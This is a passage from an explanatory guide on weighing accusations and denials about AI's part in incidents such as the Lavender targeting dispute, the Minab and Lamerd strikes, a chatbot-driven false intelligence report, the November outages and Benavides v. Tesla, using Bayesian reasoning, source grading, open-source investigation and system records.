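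The disagreement over the word "database" is about description. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise treats that part of the reply as an attempt to correct the newspapers' description of Lavender. The IDF's denial depends heavily on the word "identifies". If software estimates how likely each person is to belong to Hamas and an analyst then approves the name, the military can say that the analyst made the identification. But the IDF also denied using AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that denial conflicts more directly with the officers' account.

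The best way to settle the matter would be to find out what the software computes. If it gives each person a score that it learned from data about known militants, the officers' description is fair and the IDF's is misleading. If it only gathers existing reports about a person, "database" is the better word. The IDF did not describe the fields on an analyst's screen, though it could perhaps have done so without revealing secret intelligence.

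The Conversation contrasts the denial with a 2021 Jerusalem Post report to show that military AI in Gaza was not new. That makes it more plausible that the IDF used AI in 2024, but it is little evidence of how Lavender works. The officers' direct knowledge makes their account more credible, but they are anonymous, so outsiders can't question them. The IDF's reply neither refuted nor confirmed most of their account.

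### Why silence is weak evidence

Economists have a well-known argument for assuming the worst of anyone who stays silent. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version in 1981. In a simple example, many sellers have products that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and they can prove their quality at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product rates about 50, every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The sellers who stay silent now average 25, so those above 25 speak up as well. This continues until only the worst sellers have no reason to speak.

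A company's silence shows that it has something to hide only if it has logs of the incident, outsiders know that it has them and can verify them, and publishing them has no drawbacks for the company. Under those conditions, a company whose logs cleared its AI system would publish them.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops one of those assumptions, that buyers know whether a seller has information to disclose. Without it, a seller hiding bad news can pass for one with nothing to disclose. Silence still lowers buyers' opinion of the seller, but they no longer assume the worst.

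Suppose an institution has probability *q* of holding a record that would settle the accusation, and that it publishes the record if it is innocent and hides it if it is at fault. The institution then always stays silent if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, it stays silent only when it has no record, which has probability 1 − *q*. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − *q*). For the reader who gave the claim a 56% probability after the newspaper's report, silence raises that to 93% if *q* is 90%, but only to 61% if *q* is 20%.

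An innocent institution also often has reasons not to publish. Lawyers often advise clients to say nothing, since opponents can use any statement in court. Secrecy rules may forbid officials to release a record that would clear them, and investigators may ask everyone to wait. Suppose *q* is 90% but an innocent institution would publish the record only one time in five. It would then stay silent 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 1.2, and the reader ends up 60% confident in the claim instead of 93%.

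The dispute over Minab shows why an institution's silence during an open investigation is hard to interpret. Central Command declined to discuss AI's part in the strike because the inquiry was not finished. Stewart and Ali write that Reuters had reported as early as 5 March that an initial internal investigation found US forces likely responsible for the strike. The military therefore already had an unfavorable finding while officials were saying little in public, but they could have given the same reason for staying quiet if the finding had been favorable.

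Some governments also routinely ignore certain questioners. Washington did not answer the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, and Iran's own government left nearly three dozen of the mission's requests unanswered, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If a government rarely answers a particular body, another unanswered letter is very weak evidence.

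Silence should count for more as the innocent reasons for it run out. Central Command has had a version of the Minab report since April, but the administration had still not released the findings in mid-September, the Associated Press reported. By then it was reasonable to suspect that the report would embarrass the Pentagon, but much less reasonable to conclude that AI was the reason, since outdated intelligence or cuts to the civilian-protection team would also be embarrassing.

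### Measured track records

An institution's past denials could in principle supply the numbers for Bayes' rule. The best-known attempt to check a large set of official findings is a New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan, published in December 2021. It drew on more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military had rejected most of the reports as not credible, often because its logs showed no strike at that place and time, the report gave too little detail, or video of the strike showed no civilians. Khan visited dozens of sites and found deaths that the military had missed or undercounted.

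The reasons for rejection show how an honest official can issue a false denial. A log may contain the wrong coordinates, and a drone camera can't see a family inside a house. Staff who search such records and find nothing may believe that nothing happened. "We found no evidence" therefore means little unless the institution explains where it looked and whether it spoke to anyone at the scene.

Khan's work does not show how often the Pentagon was wrong to reject a report, because the sites were not a random sample of the rejected reports. Some of the rejections were probably correct.

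The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), though the count left out deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Because the Pentagon sometimes confirms reports of harm, its denials are slightly better evidence than they would be if it denied everything.

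Comparable figures for companies are hard to find. A study would need a list of accusations that companies had denied, including obscure ones, and a reliable verdict on each, but many disputes end in private settlements that produce no verdict. The cases people remember are a poor substitute. The British Post Office's long defence of its faulty Horizon accounting software became famous because it was false, while Tesla's correct denials after some crashes got less attention.

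### Two American denials in the Iran war

The US military issued two denials during the 2026 war, with very different outcomes. Neither was about an AI system's decisions, but both show what outsiders can achieve by checking a denial.

The first concerns Lamerd, a city in southern Iran. On 28 February, the day of the Minab strike, missiles exploded above a sports complex and two residential neighbourhoods there. Iranian officials counted at least 21 dead civilians, and the UN mission later reported 22. The suspected weapon was the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a new American missile that bursts in mid-air and sprays tens of thousands of tungsten pellets.

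Central Command replied on 31 March with a checkable denial (Seapower, *CENTCOM Refutes Media Claims of U.S. Strikes in Lamerd, Iran*, 2026). It said US forces had launched no strikes into the city "or anywhere within 30 miles" on the first day of the war. It also said a PrSM is 13 feet long, while the missile in a widely shared video looked about twice that length and matched the Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile.

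On the day it appeared, the statement deserved much more weight than a blanket denial because it gave analysts a measurement to test and named another weapon. But checking cast doubt on its details. In *New US missile left wide path of death and destruction* (Frankel, 2026), weapons experts said that the Hoveyzeh has a rounded engine and that the missile in the video does not match it. According to Common Dreams, the military analyst Shahryar Pasandideh said no public information suggested that Iranian cruise missiles can burst in mid-air, let alone scatter tungsten pellets.

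Frankel also spoke to six weapons experts, including two former military officials, all of whom believed PrSMs had hit Lamerd. Israel said it had not struck that far south on the first day. Central Command had itself announced on 4 March that it had used PrSMs in Iran, calling this a "historic first", but did not say where. Airwars mapped the damage and found that civilians had been killed up to 50 metres from the explosions. The marks on walls, streets and vehicles were consistent with a burst of pellets.

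Six experts who study the same videos are not six independent sources. But the pellet marks and the missile's outline are different kinds of evidence, and both suggest a PrSM.

Outsiders still can't test the 30-mile claim directly, because the US military holds the launch records. Central Command could in theory have misidentified the missile in the video and still been right that no American unit fired on Lamerd. That would mean another country fired a weapon that behaves like a PrSM, and no one has identified a plausible candidate. When Frankel asked about the new findings, Central Command repeated its denial, citing an earlier review. Its commander had told Congress in May that it was investigating only one case of US fire killing civilians, at Minab. In September the UN mission attributed the Lamerd strike to the United States. The evidence now strongly favours that conclusion, and repeating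 the denial without releasing the review does little to weaken it.

The second denial concerned the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. An X account that claimed to belong to the Iranian press posted a video of the ship on fire, and President Trump at first believed it. A US general then told him that the carrier was undamaged. The general was right, and the video was AI-generated.

Learning that the video is fake removes the main reason to think the ship was damaged, though it does not by itself prove that the ship is undamaged. The denial was also credible because thousands of sailors serve on a carrier, and they have families and phones, so a false denial would probably have been exposed within days. Far fewer people know whether an American unit fired at Lamerd, and secrecy rules bind them, so a false or mistaken denial could last for years. Also, the general was briefing the president,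 who could order others to check, while Central Command was answering journalists, who could not.

### From track records to a new AI dispute

Even a perfect count of past denials would be easy to misuse. One agency might face 100 accusations, of which 30 are true, and deny them all. Another might face 130, of which 60 are true, admit 30 of the true ones, and deny the rest. Each would have issued 100 denials, 30 of them false, so their denial records would look identical.

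If an agency denies every accusation, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. If it denies all of the false accusations but only half of the true ones, the ratio is 0.5, and a denial would lower a reader's probability from 56% to about 38%. To tell which kind of agency they are dealing with, researchers have to count its past admissions as well as the denials that proved false.

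Real counts are also skewed because they include only the disputes that someone resolved. A journalist is more likely to spend months on a denial that already looks doubtful, which makes the institution seem less honest than it is. But if an institution hides its records well, its false denials may never be exposed, and it will seem more honest.

Applying a rate from one kind of question to another is also risky. Khan examined whether air strikes had killed civilians, which an air force can at least begin to answer with a list of its own strikes. An institution has a harder time finding out whether software contributed to a decision, because its spokesperson would need the system's logs and honest interviews with the people who used it. Sincere denials about AI may therefore be wrong more often than sincere denials about air strikes. But accusations about AI may also be wrong more often,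 since the people who make them usually can't inspect the system either.

An institution's history is most useful when the institution has so far said only "this is false". It can also show what mistakes the institution tends to make. Khan's findings, for example, are a good reason to ask the Pentagon whether it looked beyond its own strike logs. Once an institution makes a specific factual claim, such as a missile's length or a coding tool's default settings, testing that claim is better than arguing about the institution's reputation.

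## Assessing the people and documents behind a claim

An accusation should be judged the same way as a denial, by asking how much more likely the person would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Reporters, lawyers and intelligence analysts look for several signals that help answer this, though any of them can mislead.

### Signs of a credible source

People who saw an event have fewer ways to be wrong about it than people who only heard about it. If each person in a chain passes on a message accurately 90% of the time, the message is still accurate after four retellings only about 66% of the time. But people easily mistake direct access to one part of an event for access to the whole. The Israeli officers who used the Lavender software could describe how long they spent on each name, but they may never have seen how it produced its results.

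A source who gives a date, a place and a software version risks being proved wrong by anyone with the records. Liars have reason to avoid that risk, so checkable details are more common in true accounts. Vivid details that nobody can check, such as the look on a commander's face, make a story more convincing but no more likely to be true. A precise detail can also be wrong, as Central Command's comparison of missiles at Lamerd appears to have been. And honest sources sometimes keep details vague so that their employer can't identify them.

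People seldom invent stories that damage themselves, so American courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement as evidence if the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was clearly against that person's own interest. But it can be hard to tell what the speaker's interest is. For example, Amazon's "user error" explanation embarrassed its engineers but protected a product it sells.

An internal email or test report written before a dispute has an advantage over any later interview, because its author did not know anyone would argue over it. But people can forge documents, and AI makes that easier. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*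 (2026). A genuine document can also mislead, since it may be a draft or contain an honest mistake. Amazon's internal document on its website failures had two versions, and only one named AI as a factor.

A source who has often been right is more likely to be right again, because honesty and good access tend to last. But the record may not carry over to a new subject, since an official who reliably leaks news of promotions may know nothing about software. A deceiver can also pass on small truths first to build trust. Only the reporter knows an anonymous source's record, so readers have to rely on the news organisation's record instead.

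Motive matters because people who would gain from a false claim are more likely to make one, but they are often more likely to make a true one as well. Suppose an engineer with a grudge would accuse the company 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A contented colleague might speak up 10% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The colleague's accusation is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 compared with the engineer's 3. But the engineer's accusation still triples the odds that the claim is true, so readers who dismiss it because of the grudge are ignoring evidence.

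It is more useful to ask whether an account's central claim changed, and why, than whether the account changed at all. False accounts often change under questioning because a liar has to remember the lie, but honest witnesses also vary in small details, and a rehearsed lie can stay the same for years. When the prosecutor in Minab lowered the death toll from 168 to 156, that was a reason to trust the count a little more, because a propagandist would have had little reason to lower it.

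Access, detail and consistency are overlapping signals. Someone who was present will usually give more detail and tell the story more consistently, so a reader who multiplies a separate likelihood ratio for each signal may be counting one advantage three times.

### The Admiralty system

Intelligence services often use the Admiralty Code, which grades the source separately from the information. It is named after the British body that used to run the Royal Navy, and NATO countries still use versions of it.

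| Grade of source | Meaning | Grade of information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter rates the source, mainly on record and access, and the number rates how well the information fits other known facts. An implausible rumour from a trusted engineer might rate B4, while a known liar's claim that matches satellite images and shipping records could rate E1. A single combined score might make the rumour look credible because of the engineer's reputation, or lead readers to dismiss a true report because it came from a liar.

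A rating of F or 6 means that the source or the claim cannot be judged, not that it is the worst on the scale. An employee who has never spoken to a reporter before is rated F because there is no record to judge them by, but they may be telling the truth. An analyst who treats F as a step below E would trust a source with a history of false claims more than one with no history at all.

The scheme has weaknesses. "Usually reliable" has no fixed probability, so two analysts can mean different things by the same grade. They may also rate a trusted source's information 1 or 2 out of habit, which defeats the purpose of grading the source and the information separately. A single grade can't describe a report whose claims are not equally well supported, so it is better to grade each claim.

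### Why independence matters more than numbers

The top grade for information requires other sources to confirm it, and it is easy to overestimate how many sources there really are. Suppose a claim starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and each of three sources has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, Bayes' rule allows the reader to multiply the ratios:

*3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the new odds are 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, or 87%*

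If all three are repeating one briefing, the reader has in effect heard from one source:

*the new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 43%*

If thirty people repeated that briefing, the reader's estimate would still be 43%, because their accounts would be strong evidence of what the briefer said without making it any more likely to be true.

For this calculation, sources are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Two engineers who have never met are not independent if both relied on the same faulty dashboard.

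Readers rarely know for certain whether sources share an origin, and even a small chance that they do greatly weakens their combined evidence. Suppose each source would make the statement 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which gives the ratio of 3. If the claim is false, three independent sources will all make it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but three sources relying on the same briefing will all make it 20% of the time. A 10% chance of a shared briefing therefore lowers the combined ratio from 27 to about 9, and the claim's probability from 87% to 70%. With a 50% chance of a shared briefing, the claim's probability is about 50%, not much higher than with a single source.

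The simplest way to check whether sources are independent is to ask each one how they know. Identical mistakes or unusual phrases shared between accounts also suggest a common origin.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

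*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake reportedly happened. A special operations analyst questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

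That report was a genuine military document with a false conclusion. Separate grades might have exposed the weakness. The intercepts may have come from a well-tested source, but the conclusion came from the chatbot, and anyone grading the chatbot as a source would have had to ask how reliable it was at this task.

Support for the details in CNN's story varied. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes the passage that explains the sourcing.

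| Detail | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military planes were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| What the ship was really carrying | None |

Three people therefore supplied the two details about an operation already under way, and one of them vouched for both. CNN described its sources as "familiar with the episode", which could mean they took part or read about it afterwards. If all four had read the same internal review, they would count as roughly one source for what the review found.

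The source who said "entirely false" went further than CNN could confirm, since its reporters could not learn what the cargo was. But officials called off the operation after looking into the intelligence. If this happened as described, it is good evidence that they no longer believed the report, because they would have been reluctant to cancel if they still thought nuclear components were on board. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion about how China would have reacted.

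Accounts of the official reply differ slightly. According to Schuler, the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the analyst worked, did not respond to CNN. Raw Story writes that they declined to comment, which would mean someone received the question and chose not to answer. Central Command had not answered a separate request when the news agency AFP published its own report, which The Straits Times carried as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). None of these accounts includes a denial, which slightly favours the story, though secrecy rules could also explain the silence.

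Other outlets soon repeated the story, adding no evidence and introducing some errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had produced the report. In the passage that Raw Story quotes, officials made the discovery, and the analyst had put the report together. The Jerusalem Post also attributes the claim about the planes to "the two other sources", which suggests that four people had described the operation. The summary line in The Straits Times says an analyst misidentified the cargo, while the article itself says the chatbot did. That line could mislead anyone studying AI's part in the episode.

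The sources' motives are unknown. CNN published its story six days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks expected to cover AI. Someone who wanted tighter limits on military AI would have had a reason to leak the story then, whether or not it was true.

The central story is probably true. It has four sources and a specific sequence of events, and it fits the Pentagon's public effort to give AI tools to its three million personnel. It is less certain how close the troops came to boarding. It is also unclear whether the chatbot misread good intelligence or the analyst gave it poor material, and only the manifest and the chat logs could settle that. Because nobody boarded the ship, the event would count as an AI hazard under the OECD's definitions unless it caused some other harm.

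### The November outages

The Washington Sun's report on a wave of computer failures two months later also relied on anonymous sources, but these sources were further from the events. Within a week in mid-November, Microsoft's email service went down, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their accounts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had a failure on one of its classified networks.

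*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Sun's explanation of the outages. Citing three people familiar with the private talks, the Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI models were finding security flaws in their systems, and that hurried patches (software fixes) had temporarily overwhelmed those systems. Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this account.

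If the three sources familiar with the talks gave honest and separate accounts, they are strong evidence of what the executives and the NSA said. The executives and the NSA could still have been wrong about why the computers failed. A bank executive, for example, may know why the bank's own systems failed but has no direct access to the FAA's.

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a similar explanation on the record. He said AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed and organisations were under pressure to patch them, "often all at once", on systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change". The Sun's anonymous congressional official had also described patches going in "all at once", and called it "more than the system was designed for". The resemblance could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if both had heard the same briefing.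 Warner's statement is useful because he put his name to it, but counting it as a separate source would be risky. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that he also said investigators still needed to get to the bottom of the incidents.

The institutions' public accounts were much narrower. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a "technical issue" and said it was not a cyberattack. The bank did not say what the issue was. The NSA attributed its trouble to "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". That statement neither confirms nor rules out the Sun's account. "Scheduled" and "routine" fit poorly with a rushed repair, but an agency can install an urgent patch during planned maintenance.

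The FAA at first mentioned only communication issues at several control centres. Its later statement, reproduced in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, gave far more detail without contradicting that account. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. The excess traffic came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. L3Harris, the network contractor, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site, and the network recovered when the company blocked both sites.

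The recovery is good evidence that the traffic from those sites caused the disruption. A false account would also be risky for the FAA, because L3Harris has the records and a strong motive to object. But the FAA had its own interest in blaming old equipment rather than its modernisation programme, and it used the same statement to argue for more modernisation. Unnamed sources described the cause a little differently in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, saying that an update to the network had led to a reboot, a crash and the outage. Both versions involve a change to the network, but neither the FAA nor the sources described it as a security patch, let alone one for a flaw that AI had found, and the FAA was still looking for the root cause.

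Other officials supported parts of the Sun's explanation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that many organisations were patching outdated systems and that failures happen when they do. He does not mention AI in the remarks that Tucker and Toropin quote. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were "different in their causation". That counts against a single technical fault, but the same rush to update could still have caused several different faults.

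There is also good evidence that the hurry was real. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. The Journal also found that most of the affected organisations blamed upgrades that had gone wrong. This makes the Sun's explanation more plausible in general. But when organisations install so many patches, some failures will happen soon after a patch by chance, and many upgrades have nothing to do with security.

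The bankers' reported explanation was partly against their interest, since they were admitting that they had broken their own systems. But it was also fairly flattering, because urgent work against AI-equipped hackers sounds better than a careless upgrade. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, presented the claim as a public admission, though neither JPMorgan Chase nor the NSA had admitted this in its public statement. Tangermann is more careful in the article itself, noting that there is "nuance in exactly how" AI was involved.

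For each outage, three things remain unproven: that a security patch was installed shortly before the failure, that the patch caused it, and that AI had found the flaw. The FAA's account comes closest to supporting the second, but it involves a router, whereas the Sun's explanation requires a patch. An organisation's change records, which list what its engineers installed and when, could settle the first point and help with the second. To prove the third, someone would have to trace the patch back to whoever reported the flaw. Even then, AI would be at most a contributory cause, because people decided how fast to install the fixes and how much to test them first.

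## Checking a claim against records, images and tests

When people's accounts can't settle a dispute, outsiders can examine public images and data, obtain the system's own records, or test the system themselves. Images are best for establishing that an event happened. Records can show what the system did on the day of the incident, and tests show how it tends to behave.

### Open-source investigation

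An *open-source investigation* checks an event against publicly available images, data and documents. The best-known guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses, but most of its method suits any disputed event. In an invented case, a video on social media appears to show a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, and the taxi company says none of its cars hit anyone that day.

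The investigator first saves the video, because the platform may soon delete it for breaking its rules. Graphic footage is among the most likely to be removed. For use in court, the investigator needs at least the page's web address, its source code and a full-page screenshot with the date and time. A careful investigator also keeps the video file, the comments and the uploader's details, and calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing a single pixel would change the hash, so anyone can later confirm that the file is the one the investigator collected. The investigator then leaves that copy untouched, works on a duplicate, and keeps a *chain of custody*, a written record of everyone who has handled the file. These precautions only rule out changes made after collection, so the investigator must still check whether the video was fake to begin with.

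The next step is to look for the earliest copy, such as by searching the web for single frames. If the same video appeared two years ago, it can't show a crash from this week. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence, because the video may have circulated in private messages before anyone posted it. The uploader's other posts may show whether they were in the city at the time. *Metadata*, the hidden information in a file about when, where and how someone made it, would also help, but platforms often remove it.

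Investigators establish where the video was filmed by matching its buildings, road markings and hills to maps and satellite images. They can use shadows to establish the time. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon equals an object's height divided by the length of its shadow, so a three-metre signpost with a three-metre shadow means the sun was at 45 degrees. The sun usually passes through the same angle twice a day, and the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. But the sun's path is nearly the same on pairs of dates each year, so shadows are better for finding the hour of a known day than for finding the date. Weather records or a shop sign that changed recently may narrow the date. Shadows can't be used at night or under heavy cloud.

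Objects in the picture can help show who was involved. The taxi's paintwork and roof sensors might identify its operator. For military cases, *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) suggests comparing weapons with the Open Source Munitions Portal and following aircraft and ships on public tracking sites. ProPublica reported that investigators at the group Bellingcat authenticated the video of a Tomahawk next to the Minab school. The type of weapon identifies who fired it only if few possible attackers own one. OHCHR also warns against letting untrained people identify individuals from their faces or bodies, because amateurs often get this wrong.

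The investigator should look for evidence against the claim throughout. OHCHR recommends working with several explanations at once and deciding early what would count as exonerating information. In the taxi case, the car might belong to a rival company, a human safety driver might have been steering, or the cyclist might have ridden through a red light. The investigator can look for signs of each explanation, such as a person's hands on the wheel or a traffic signal in the background. Using several search engines also helps, because results vary with the search terms, the device and its location.

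### What images leave out

If these checks show that the video is a genuine recording of the company's car hitting a cyclist on the day in question, then the company's denial was false. But the video may still not show whether the software was driving, what it detected, or why the car didn't brake.

A camera usually records the result of a decision, and very different decisions can have the same visible result. The ruins at Minab would look identical whether Maven had recommended the school, an analyst had picked it years earlier, or a commander had overruled a warning, so images of them have a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the question of AI's role. Identifying the victims by name took months of work with public information, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, but the names can't show how the building got onto a target list.

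Images of a screen are an exception, because they can capture what the software displayed, as when a passenger films a car's dashboard. Screenshots of chatbot answers are common, but they are weak evidence alone, since anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking the picture. A link to the conversation on the company's website is much better, because the user can't easily alter the answer there.

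### AI-generated fakes

The cover of the 2020 Berkeley Protocol is a fake satellite image made with AI, but the guide gives little advice on fakes. It recommends examining the file forensically for signs of alteration, but a video generated entirely by AI is not an altered version of an original. Platforms also compress uploaded files, which can destroy subtle traces. OHCHR issued another edition in 2022, also before convincing AI video became cheap.

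Software for detecting fake videos is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 10% of genuine videos, and that five of every 100 videos an investigator checks are fake. On average, it will flag 4.5 fakes and 9.5 genuine videos, so a flagged video is about twice as likely to be genuine as fake. Some cameras attach a digital signature that records a file's origin. A valid signature is good evidence of that origin, but a missing one means little because most footage never had one.

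Checking the video against other evidence is usually more useful. A real collision leaves a damaged car, a hospital record and perhaps footage from a second camera, and a forger would have to make all of these consistent.

As people learn that video can be faked, institutions can also dismiss genuine footage more easily. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). An institution that calls a video AI-generated is making a factual claim, and it should be able to point to an error in the footage or show that the scene did not exist.

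### What system records can show

Records from the system itself can answer the questions that images leave open, though each kind has its own gaps.

| Record | What it can show | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data | Speed, use of the pedals, what the sensors detected, whether driver assistance was on | Crash damage, overwritten memory, formats that only the maker can easily read |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and what the system answered | Hidden instructions, uploaded files and earlier conversation |
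| Version numbers | Which software was running and whether it changed afterwards | One product name can cover several versions |
| Access logs | Who opened a result, when, and whether they overrode it | Opening a page does not prove that anyone read it |

Records can clear a system as well as implicate it. For example, Law360 reported that the driver in the Katy wreck had overridden Autopilot, which a photograph of the wreck would not have shown.

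### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida shows how much can depend on finding one set of data. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

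Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the *collision snapshot*, a package of data that the car's Autopilot computer assembles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can use it to make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and how it responded. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had already produced all the car log data it had.

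When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system splits it into files, spreads them across its servers, and indexes them by identification numbers for the computer and the trip. The files were on Tesla's servers, but Tesla says it searched the index for those numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer may install updates and overwrite old data. The court instead allowed engineers to make a bit-for-bit copy of the memory, according to Electrek (2025). Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something else overwrites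 them. In the copy, the hacker found within minutes key data that the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

The data also contradicted a Tesla technician's testimony. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where the technician said the data was corrupted. He later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

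The augmented video the hacker made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said the radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away. That supports their argument that the car could have warned McGee, but it doesn't refute Tesla's argument that he had time to react.

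Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. An Autopilot manager had testified that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy, but Bloom did not find that Tesla had acted deliberately. Electrek's claim that Tesla lied goes further than her finding.

Electrek's later article *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says the judge in this case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Those sanctions appear to come from a different lawsuit, over a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala, which Electrek covered in *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. Anyone who relied on the later article without reading Bloom's order would believe the opposite of her main finding.

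On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). In effect, it treated Tesla's technology as a contributing cause. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The size of the award is a poor guide to how badly the software performed. A person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

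Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December. If the court only reduces the punitive damages, the jury's division of fault will stand.

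### What to ask an institution to preserve

The *Benavides* plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers for five years. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes a lawyer, Mike Nelson, who advises owners to make their insurer hold a wrecked car until someone has worked out what happened. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, adds in Insurance Journal that nobody should touch the car's computer and that its memory card needs a forensic chain of custody. Preserving the computer may not be enough in future, because the hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

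Anyone can ask an institution to keep its records, although usually only a court or another authority can force it to. The request should go out within days, because some companies delete logs after a month, and it should name particular records:

- the full input and output, including the developer's hidden instructions and any files or web pages that the system read;
- the exact software version and settings, and a list of changes made shortly before and after the event;
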